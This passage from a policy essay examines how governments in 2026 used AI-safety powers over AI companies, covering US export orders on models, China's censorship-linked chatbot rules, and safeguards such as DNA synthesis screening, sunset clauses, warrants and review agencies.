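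Some critics suspected retaliation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media during their dispute. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part, though he doesn't rely on this. The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence against revenge as the only motive. OpenAI had signed its own contract for classified work, yet on 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, reports that OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

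Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI received a request rather than an order. But the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

### An unpublished framework

In early August the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework for the June order's scheme but didn't publish it. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides what standards the best models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a group much friendlier to the technology industry, had already called the June order a licensing regime in disguise.

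In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The government can justify keeping its hacking tests secret because they could help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding the rules about who must take the tests and what happens if a model fails. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether a company is free to decline the tests.

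The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly make the Republican Party, but not the Democratic Party, a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the excluded party might never find out if the scheme were unpublished.

In the autumn, Michael made the threat behind the voluntary scheme more explicit. After joining Trump's new AI task force, he vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that don't cooperate with the government (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, so using them to make American companies cooperate would be function creep. Michael could answer that Congress has given the government no better way to stop a dangerous release. Even the Center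 for American Progress thinks the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, with review by the courts.

In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. This is one of the government's better cases for secrecy, since banks and hospitals need time to replace encryption before criminals learn how to break it. But the NSA also breaks codes, and would benefit from knowing about a weakness that others didn't. On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

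| Government action in 2026 | Legal basis | Ways to challenge it | Still unproved or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of Anthropic, March | Two procurement laws | Courts, which have so far disagreed | Whether Anthropic would ever disable or sabotage Claude, and whether the Pentagon wanted it for domestic surveillance |
| Executive order on testing, June | No statute cited | Few, since taking part is officially voluntary | How officials choose models and trusted partners |
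| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export control law | Courts, on narrow grounds | How serious the flaw was, and whether officials wanted revenge |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | None: a request | Refusal by OpenAI | What officials would have done if OpenAI had refused |
| Framework for new models, August | Unpublished | Few while the text is secret | Whether companies can decline |
| Request to pause cryptography research, reported in December | None: a request | Refusal by the companies | Whether officials would follow it with an order |

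### Power that rarely reaches a judge

J. Benton Heath, a law professor at Temple University, foresaw much of this in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, which he wrote for Just Security just after the June executive order. A chokepoint is a place in a network that everyone has to pass through, such as a payment system or the supply of advanced chips. Heath argues that the Trump administration governs by controlling chokepoints, so that it can reward allies, punish enemies and set rules without going through Congress or the normal rulemaking process.

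Heath thinks the order could turn frontier models into another chokepoint. The NSA would choose the models by a secret method. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long partners keep their privileged access, so a model might never reach the public. He thinks courts would quickly have struck down a compulsory scheme, because no statute supports one. A voluntary scheme avoids that problem if large companies want to join, and he expects they will, because government approval would protect their lead over smaller competitors.

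Only some of Heath's predictions have come true. The government restricted new models to customers it had approved, but it allowed the public release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks. Heath also expected companies to cooperate mainly for their own advantage, but pressure seems to have mattered more in June. His point about avoiding judges has proved the most accurate. A company that agrees to a request has nothing to sue over, and its customers may never learn what it agreed to.

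The export order did involve legal compulsion, but courts have less power over it than over most government decisions. From 2001 to 2018, presidents kept many export controls in force under a declared national emergency because the earlier statute had expired. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 made the controls permanent, so officials no longer need an emergency to use them. Congress also exempted decisions under the Act from the law that normally lets courts overturn arbitrary agency actions. Lin relied partly on that law when she ruled against the Pentagon. A company challenging an export order must instead argue that it violates the Constitution or goes entirely beyond what the Act allows.

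Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, made this second argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. The argument is reasonable. When a foreigner types a question to Claude, the model stays on a server and only the answer is sent to the user, so it's doubtful that Anthropic has exported anything. But few companies would disobey to test the point, since a deliberate violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

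### The Defense Production Act

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier worries that fear of AI may normalise emergency powers before an emergency occurs. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act fits this worry because he made it over a contract term, not in response to an attack. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Trump has also named the Act among the laws that already let him deal with threats from AI.

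Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's, and direct how they allocate scarce goods and services. Deliberately refusing can bring a fine of up to 10,000 dollars or a year in prison. The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Joe Biden used this power in 2023 to require AI companies to report on their most powerful models and the results of safety tests, until President Donald Trump revoked his order in January 2025.

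The government could probably use the Defense Production Act to get computing power or an existing model from an AI company ahead of other customers. It is much less certain that the government could make Anthropic remove its limits on using its models for surveillance. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order from a customer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are among those terms. It could also object that the government was demanding a product the company doesn't sell. No court has ruled on either question.

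The Act is an example of a wartime power being used for other purposes. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention", and in October 2026 the administration turned to it to increase petrol and diesel production (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). The Act has a sunset clause. Phillips reported in September that it would expire in December unless Congress renewed it, as Congress has done dozens of times since 1950.

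Events so far have only partly borne out Frazier's worry. Hegseth never carried out his threat, and Lin used it as evidence against him. The government's most drastic step, the export order, did not require declaring an emergency. Officials who can switch off a model under a permanent law have little reason to declare an emergency, and without a declaration nobody has to renew the power each year.

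### China's rules for generative AI

China regulates chatbots mainly through the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the agency in charge of internet censorship, issued them with six other government bodies. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or to models that a company uses only internally.

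China's rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". One article bans both content that promotes terrorism, violence or ethnic hatred and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The law therefore puts a call for free elections in the same category of banned content as instructions for an attack.

In China, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice this covers almost any public chatbot. The company tests its own model and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with details of its training data, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials run their own tests before they accept the filing. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that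 many of the officials' questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. The procedure is officially only a filing, but a company can't launch a public chatbot without completing it. The regulator had accepted 346 services by March 2025.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024, which became a national standard the following year, closely combines safety rules with censorship. It lists 31 risks, ranging from subversion and terrorism to discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. Companies must keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. They must also test the model on at least 300 questions drawn from a bank of questions it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

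The standard also includes a second set of questions that the model is supposed to answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them. Some of these questions concern China's political system, history and national heroes. To pass, a developer therefore has to teach the model acceptable answers rather than train it to avoid politics altogether.

Users in China can't easily stay anonymous. Since January 2023, rules on synthetic media have required providers to verify users' identities, typically through a phone number, and Chinese phone companies register each number to an identity document. Under the *Interim Measures*, a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activities must warn or restrict that person, keep records and report the matter to the authorities. OpenAI's referrals to the police work in a similar way, but Chinese law also makes much political speech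 illegal, so the same monitoring leads providers to report dissidents as well as would-be bombers to the state.

China's more recent rules also combine public protection with political control. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a visible label and hidden data that identify its source. This helps people recognise fake videos, and may also help officials trace satirical ones. If a user asks for content without the visible label, the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, add the law's first mention of AI and call for closer monitoring of its risks. They also raise the maximum fine for failing to stop the spread of banned content to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). In December 2025 the regulator proposed rules for AI companions that would require a human to take over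 when a user threatens suicide, and would ban companions from producing content that endangers national security or harms national honour.

Many of these duties have a real safety purpose. China has serious problems with AI-assisted fraud, and a chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb is useful under any government. But a Chinese company can't keep the protection against terrorism and drop the political tests, and no independent court can remove them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home escapes the monitoring, although a Chinese model's training may still make it avoid certain subjects. Nobody outside the government knows how many people have got into trouble over something they typed to a chatbot.

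### From control of companies to control of citizens

The Chinese government uses AI security rules to control what people can read and say. In the United States, officials decided in 2026 which companies could sell to the government and when some models could reach the public. None of these actions is known to have given officials access to users' conversations or to have changed what a public chatbot says about politics. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against a company that had criticised it, which is a serious abuse of power, but the appeals court did not find retaliation in the parallel case.

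Government power over AI companies could become power over citizens in several ways, and the June export order nearly started one of them. Anthropic shut off access for everyone, including Americans, because it didn't know which customers were American. A company that expects another such order has a strong incentive to check every customer's nationality so that it can keep serving Americans, even if the government doesn't require identity checks. Once the company linked names to accounts, officials could demand a particular person's conversations. They could also require the company to keep better records or run new searches before releasing its next model.

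Officials could also use their control over releases to influence what models say. Trump's 2025 executive order against "woke AI" already sets standards for the political neutrality of models that federal agencies buy. A government can reasonably do this for its own purchases, but if it secretly made similar demands before approving a public release, every user would get answers that suited the president. Courts would probably strike down an open demand under the First Amendment, but a secret one would succeed if the company would rather launch quickly than sue.

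Repression could also grow through the government's own use of AI, even if public chatbots don't change. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and lost its contracts. Other suppliers may decide not to object. An agency could then use their models to search Americans' messages, movements and purchases on a scale that would once have needed thousands of analysts.

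The United States still has obstacles to this that China lacks. Anthropic sued the government and won in one court, a customer challenged the export order within 11 days, and newspapers reported officials' private requests. Those obstacles work only if someone knows about a demand and is willing to fight it, and a company with billions of dollars depending on its next release may not be willing.

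## Ways to reduce misuse that give governments less power

Governments need fewer powers over AI companies and their users if attacks are harder to carry out or do less damage. Secure software, vaccines and clean indoor air all help, and none of them requires monitoring how people use AI. They support the argument's fourth premise, that other measures can reduce misuse while giving governments less power. But some attacks would get past these defenses, so the premise also depends on whether governments can design narrow controls and keep them narrow.

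### Protecting targets

Repairing software is the clearest example. In two pilots, the British government used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its own systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Such repairs help protect a system whichever model a criminal uses, including an open-weight one that nobody monitors. The NCSC found that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the recent AI-assisted attacks it saw, which suggests that defenders still have a lot to gain.

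This work does create a sensitive list of unfixed flaws. Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, a spy agency, so it faces the same conflict as the NSA between fixing flaws and exploiting them.

Controls on dangerous materials involve checking only the buyers of a few products. In 2004 staff at a London storage depot reported 600 kilograms of ammonium nitrate fertiliser to police, who secretly swapped it for a harmless substance before the plotters could make a bomb. Such controls work less well against patient attackers. Anders Breivik rented a farm so that his order for several tonnes of fertiliser would look normal, and his bomb killed eight people in Oslo in July 2011.

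Defences against a pandemic work whether it starts naturally or in a terrorist's laboratory. Britain approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut that to 100 days. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that a vaccine that fast would have saved about 8 million lives by the end of 2021.

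Air filters and respirators can help before a vaccine exists, and no government could use them to find its critics. Researchers in Cambridge, England, sampled the air on a hospital's COVID-19 ward in early 2021. They found the virus on all five days before they turned on air filters, on none of the five days with the filters running, and on four of the five days after they turned them off. The study didn't measure how many infections the filters prevented. Reusable respirators cost roughly $30 each, so a government could equip 50 million essential workers for about $1.5 billion.

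### The case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave a political reason for preferring such measures in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argues that people need a strong protector when attack is easy, and that this protector can then dominate them. Small communities can, in his view, look after themselves if defence is easy, as mountains helped the Swiss to do. He wants inventors to speed up technologies that protect people without a central authority deciding who is dangerous. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive or decentralised and "acc" for acceleration.

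Defence doesn't always favour freedom, though. Mountains have protected warlords as well as Swiss farmers, and strong defences can protect a dictator from his neighbours. Some defensive technology also collects personal data. Tracing infected people's contacts produced the records that Singapore's police later used, although testing a city's sewage for viruses reveals almost nothing about any individual. Buterin's argument is therefore most convincing for defences such as vaccines and secure software, which protect people without identifying them.

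Buterin himself doubts that defence will be enough if superhuman AI arrives soon. In January 2025 he proposed, as a last resort, a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies all signed a new permission every week. One permission would cover every chip, so nobody could use the system to shut down a single newspaper or country. The system would therefore be much harder to abuse than the individual permits that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but useless against a small group of terrorists, since stopping their chips would mean stopping everyone else's.

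*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a more practical argument for defence, based on the same fall in training costs that weakens controls on chips. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least 4.6 million dollars in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, and 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024.

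Bernardi and colleagues also recommend reducing the harm an AI ability does once people have it. A society can make harmful use harder or riskier, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a power grid, this could mean agreements to prosecute attackers abroad, AI-assisted defence, and spare equipment with a plan for rapid repairs. But some of their suggestions give new power to whoever carries them out. For example, they mention protecting elections by verifying that social media accounts belong to humans, which could make anonymous criticism harder.

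### When defence comes too late

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would arrive too late to stop a fast-spreading pathogen by itself. Suppose an attacker infects 100 people and the number of infections doubles every three days. After 60 days, about 100 million people would have caught the disease. If masks and clean air lengthened the doubling time to ten days, about 100,000 people would have caught it after 100 days, and the vaccine would arrive in time to help nearly everyone.

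These invented numbers assume that officials notice the outbreak at once and that people already have the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the structure of the American biosecurity system leaves it unable to detect or respond to some kinds of threat. Governments also neglect defences between pandemics. The United States handed out tens of millions of respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. Masks that people put on only after the first deaths would also come too late against a disease that spread for months before making anyone ill.

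*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) presents preparedness as a deterrent. Preparedness may deter a group that wants a spectacular success, but it is unlikely to deter someone who would be satisfied with killing thousands. The objection therefore holds for some biological attacks, which is a good reason to control a few of the materials that attackers need.

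### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence of letters they want. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) reports that scientists first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, when it cost more than 10 dollars per letter, and that the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and checks who the customer is. This safety measure relies on surveillance, but only of the few people who order DNA.

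Members of an industry consortium already voluntarily screen an estimated 80 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* that two decades of voluntary measures haven't achieved enough. It estimates that the risk will fall meaningfully only if about 80 per cent of companies screen. The consortium's figure is a share of DNA rather than of companies, and an attacker needs only one small company that doesn't screen.

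#### How to hide the order

Ordinary screening of DNA orders can reveal trade secrets to whoever does it, and a public list of dangerous sequences could help attackers. Baum and colleagues designed SecureDNA to avoid both problems. The DNA maker's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a code that nobody can directly reverse. The system then compares these codes with those of dangerous sequences.

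A simple code of this kind would be easy to break, because an attacker could encode every likely sequence and look for matches. SecureDNA therefore uses a secret key divided among several servers. The DNA maker disguises each piece with a random number before sending it. The servers apply the key without seeing the piece, and the DNA maker removes the disguise to get the finished code. In one example, any three of five servers can do this together, so a thief would have to break into three at once. The system also regularly replaces the servers' shares of the key.

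The check reveals nothing about the sequence to the servers. It shows the database the order's length and, if something matches, which coded hazard it matched. It may also show that two customers ordered the same piece. The database then accepts the order, refuses it or issues a warning, and signs a dated certificate that the check took place. The DNA maker still knows the whole sequence, because it has to make the DNA.

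Baum and colleagues tested the DNA screening system on more than 67 million letters of DNA from real orders. It refused 0.41 per cent of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. They estimate that it would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. Approved laboratories can get an electronic exemption from their biosafety officer, who receives a notice whenever they use it. DNA screening compares a product with a list, so it produces far fewer false alarms than chatbot monitoring, which has to infer people's intentions.

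An authoritarian government could abuse even this system, because its design allows secret entries that prevent anyone from reading the full list of hazards. This secrecy keeps dangerous information from attackers, but it could also let an official ban a harmless gene without the public finding out. All the entries in the prototype were public. Baum and colleagues also suggest storing the coded orders and giving the old keys to trusted parties, who could release the keys after a catastrophe to trace its source. If those parties were dishonest, they could also use the keys to search past orders for a rival company's invention.

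#### The American rules

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require laboratories with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the rules. Suppliers must screen every order for DNA of 50 letters or more, verify their customers and report flagged orders. The companies that run the screening software will also report flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI. Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job an approved screener hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and a laboratory that breaks it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

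Suppliers must keep records of screening and of their dealings with customers for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The period was three years under the 2024 rules, according to a guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). A longer period helps investigators who discover a plot late, but it also leaves more data for a future government to misuse. A supplier could keep the evidence behind flagged orders and delete records of harmless orders much sooner.

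The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's designers, welcomes it but thinks the 50-letter minimum leaves a gap (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it covers benchtop machines only if they are new, and that scientists can modify pathogens without ordering DNA. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

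AI may weaken screening by designing dangerous proteins that don't resemble known ones. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) finds that updated software can still detect many AI-altered sequences, but calls for new methods. Google DeepMind has developed an experimental watermark for AI-designed proteins (described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*), but it can help only if designers use tools that add it.

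Two bills in Congress would extend screening to all buyers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A law would also be harder to reverse than a president's policy. One president made screening a condition of research funding and the next cancelled the requirement in 2025, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

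Other countries may follow. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep their American customers, but warns that the industry could capture the regulators.

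### Do sunset clauses work?

When a government does need a new power, a sunset clause may keep it temporary. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from individual laws. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It repeatedly renewed the other two, including Section 215, until they lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate couldn't agree.

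Renewal debates can be brief. Britain's Parliament had to approve the temporary powers in its Coronavirus Act every six months. The House of Commons debated the first renewal for 90 minutes and passed it by 330 votes to 24, and it approved the third without a vote.

In Canada, a sunset clause ended two counter-terrorism powers, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning before a judge. The police had hardly used either. The Conservative government wanted to keep them but had no majority, and in February 2007 the opposition voted them down by 159 to 124. Parliament restored both in 2013.

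In 2003, Australia's Parliament gave the country's domestic intelligence agency the power to detain people for questioning. The power was due to expire after three years, but in 2006 Parliament extended it by ten. The agency had never used the power when Parliament abolished it in 2020, after two independent monitors had recommended its abolition.

These cases are too few to show how often legislatures renew powers without much thought. But the American and Canadian powers lapsed when the government couldn't control the vote, as Section 702 did in 2026. A sunset clause is therefore weakest when one party dominates the legislature, as in Mubarak's Egypt, which is also when an abuse of power is most dangerous. Sunset clauses would work better if renewal required a new bill and an independent report on what the power had achieved, and if the government had to delete the data when the power ended.

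### Warrants and separate data

A warrant requirement makes officials justify each search to a judge, but judges may still approve almost every request. Between 1979 and 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received about 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen. The refusals alone understate the court's effect, because officials changed or withdrew other applications and may have avoided submitting weak ones. Judges would still be more likely to spot a bad application if a lawyer argued for the people under surveillance.

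Legislatures can also bar the police from a particular set of data. Germany's motorway toll system has recorded the movements of lorries since 2005, and its law explicitly prohibited using the data under any other law. Starting in 2008, a lorry driver shot at hundreds of vehicles on German motorways. The police wanted the toll data but couldn't have it, so they put up their own number-plate readers on a few stretches of road and arrested him in 2013.

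The ban probably delayed the arrest, but it held even in a case where almost everyone would have sympathised with breaking it. Singapore's promise about contact-tracing data failed because an older law overrode it, whereas the German law ruled out such overrides in advance. A similar law for AI could let companies use monitoring data to ban dangerous users but require a judge's approval before police could see the data. If the law made an exception for immediate danger, a judge would need to review each use within days. Otherwise, companies could keep sending conversations to the police without any check.

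### Published orders, audits and compensation

Companies can't easily challenge an order if they don't know the reasons for it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model. Before shutting one down, officials would have to write a finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence.

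The time limit alone would have changed nothing in June 2026, because the Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5 in less than 30 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have contested it. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) also recommends giving a company time to fix the problem before officials escalate, and blocking a specific dangerous behaviour in preference to a whole model. These steps are sensible for most flaws, but the government would need a faster procedure for a flaw that criminals were already exploiting.

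Independent auditors can check secret programmes, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did with the US government's collection of phone records. But in January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. An auditing body is therefore more secure if the president can't dismiss its members and more than one institution can appoint them.

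A law could require the government to compensate a company and its customers if a court or auditor later found an emergency order unjustified, which would give officials a reason to be careful. But it might also make them hesitate in a real emergency, so an order should count as justified if officials had good evidence for it at the time, even if the danger turned out to be smaller than they thought.

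Governments' own use of AI needs limits too. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong, clear safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*). The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests one such safeguard, a Senate vote on major government AI systems. The Senate already confirms senior officials, and one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. A Senate loyal to the president would probably approve most systems, but the vote would make it harder to introduce one secretly.

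### A statutory review agency

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models. It would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that already tests models under agreements with developers. The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then issue a temporary order while outside experts examined the evidence. It would have to publish its unclassified findings, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

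The agency's response would depend on how dangerous the flaw was. A company might only need to fix a small flaw, but for a more serious one the agency could require closer monitoring or limit access to fewer customers. Courts could review the agency's decisions, and Congress would have to reauthorise it periodically.

The main objection is that AI companies would capture the agency or that a president would use it against opponents. Rasser replies that the present system is worse, because Amazon's private report about a competitor led to the June order without any known independent check. To protect the agency, he proposes fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, limits on moving between the agency and the industry, several competing outside evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of company fees. He acknowledges that CAISI, with about 30 staff, is too small and too exposed to political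 pressure to do the job now.

Rasser is right that, in an emergency, written reasons and short deadlines would clearly improve on a private letter. But he goes too far in claiming that his agency would carry strictly less risk of capture than the present system. Today officials have to stretch an old law each time they intervene, and they may lose in court. His agency would have clear authority over every frontier release, so a captured agency could do damage far more often. A 30-day review also burdens a small developer proportionally more than a large one.

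Giving an agency less power over model releases might be safer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model but can't block it, and developers may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. These limits would stop an official from holding up a company's model indefinitely. The institute warns that the framework works only if CAISI has enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

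Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which combines transparency rules, independent audits and incident reports with an emergency power, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The audits and reports would be useful even without the emergency power, so Congress could have that power expire before the rest of the law.

Texas has put its state agencies through periodic reauthorisation since 1977. It has abolished about 40 outright, but most of the agencies it reviewed survived. This suggests that Rasser's sunset would be more likely to lead to reforms than to the agency's closure.

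### If companies decide instead

Limiting government power could leave companies to decide who may use AI. They already decide whom to ban, which customers get the best models and when to call the police. As Lawfare notes, they also increasingly learn what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that have to defend against misuse. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should treat these companies' security as its own responsibility rather than leave it to business decisions.

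Under American law, companies are freer than the government to restrict speech. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that a government restriction on releasing open-weight models would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. A company can refuse to serve a journalist without facing that obstacle, but it can't arrest the journalist, who can try a competitor or run an open-weight model.

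That difference shrinks if all the leading companies ban the same people, or if the government can privately ask the companies for help. Officials can then use a company's power without the limits that apply to their own. So a government that gives up its own monitoring but lets companies keep all the data they collect has done little to limit its power.

Rules can restrict companies without giving officials access to users. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to tell users why they have been suspended and to consider their complaints. Rules for AI companies could do the same and limit how long they keep conversations. Officials would need the power to inspect a company's procedures and fine it, but they wouldn't need to read users' messages. The objection that companies have too much power over users is therefore a strong reason not to rely on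 their goodwill, but it does little to justify giving the state the same power. It also has little force against vaccines and secure software, which don't let anybody decide who may use AI.

### Questions for any proposed measure

Six questions can help people judge a measure before a government adopts it. The table applies them to DNA screening, both under the new American policy and in a system like SecureDNA.

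| Question | American policy of 2026 | System like SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|
| What does it prevent? | Orders of known hazards through certified suppliers, with gaps for private buyers and older machines | The same orders wherever DNA makers use it, but fewer AI-designed hazards over time |
| Who holds the data? | Suppliers and screeners, plus the FBI or other agencies for flagged orders | DNA makers hold the sequences, and the screening system sees only codes |
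| What else could it be used for? | Finding out who works on a particular gene, or stealing trade secrets | Secretly banning harmless sequences, or searching stored codes if the keys are released |
| When does it end? | No end date, with a review at least every four years | Whenever the law that requires it ends |
| Who can stop it? | The president or Congress, and courts if someone sues | The operators of the servers, though machines that depend on them would stop too |
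| Would it be tolerable under the worst plausible government? | Mostly, if suppliers delete harmless orders early | Yes, if outsiders can inspect the list and no single body controls the keys |

The last question matters most because a measure may outlive the government that introduced it. In a democracy with weakening courts, the worst plausible government might want to punish a university by cutting off its supply of synthetic DNA. Even without screening, it could do this by withdrawing the university's funding, but benchtop DNA synthesizers that need permission for every job would give it another way. Having several independent screeners would reduce that danger, because a laboratory refused by one could switch to another.

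An authoritarian government would learn little about its political opponents from records of DNA orders, since hardly any of them buy DNA. It would learn far more from records of what they had asked a chatbot.
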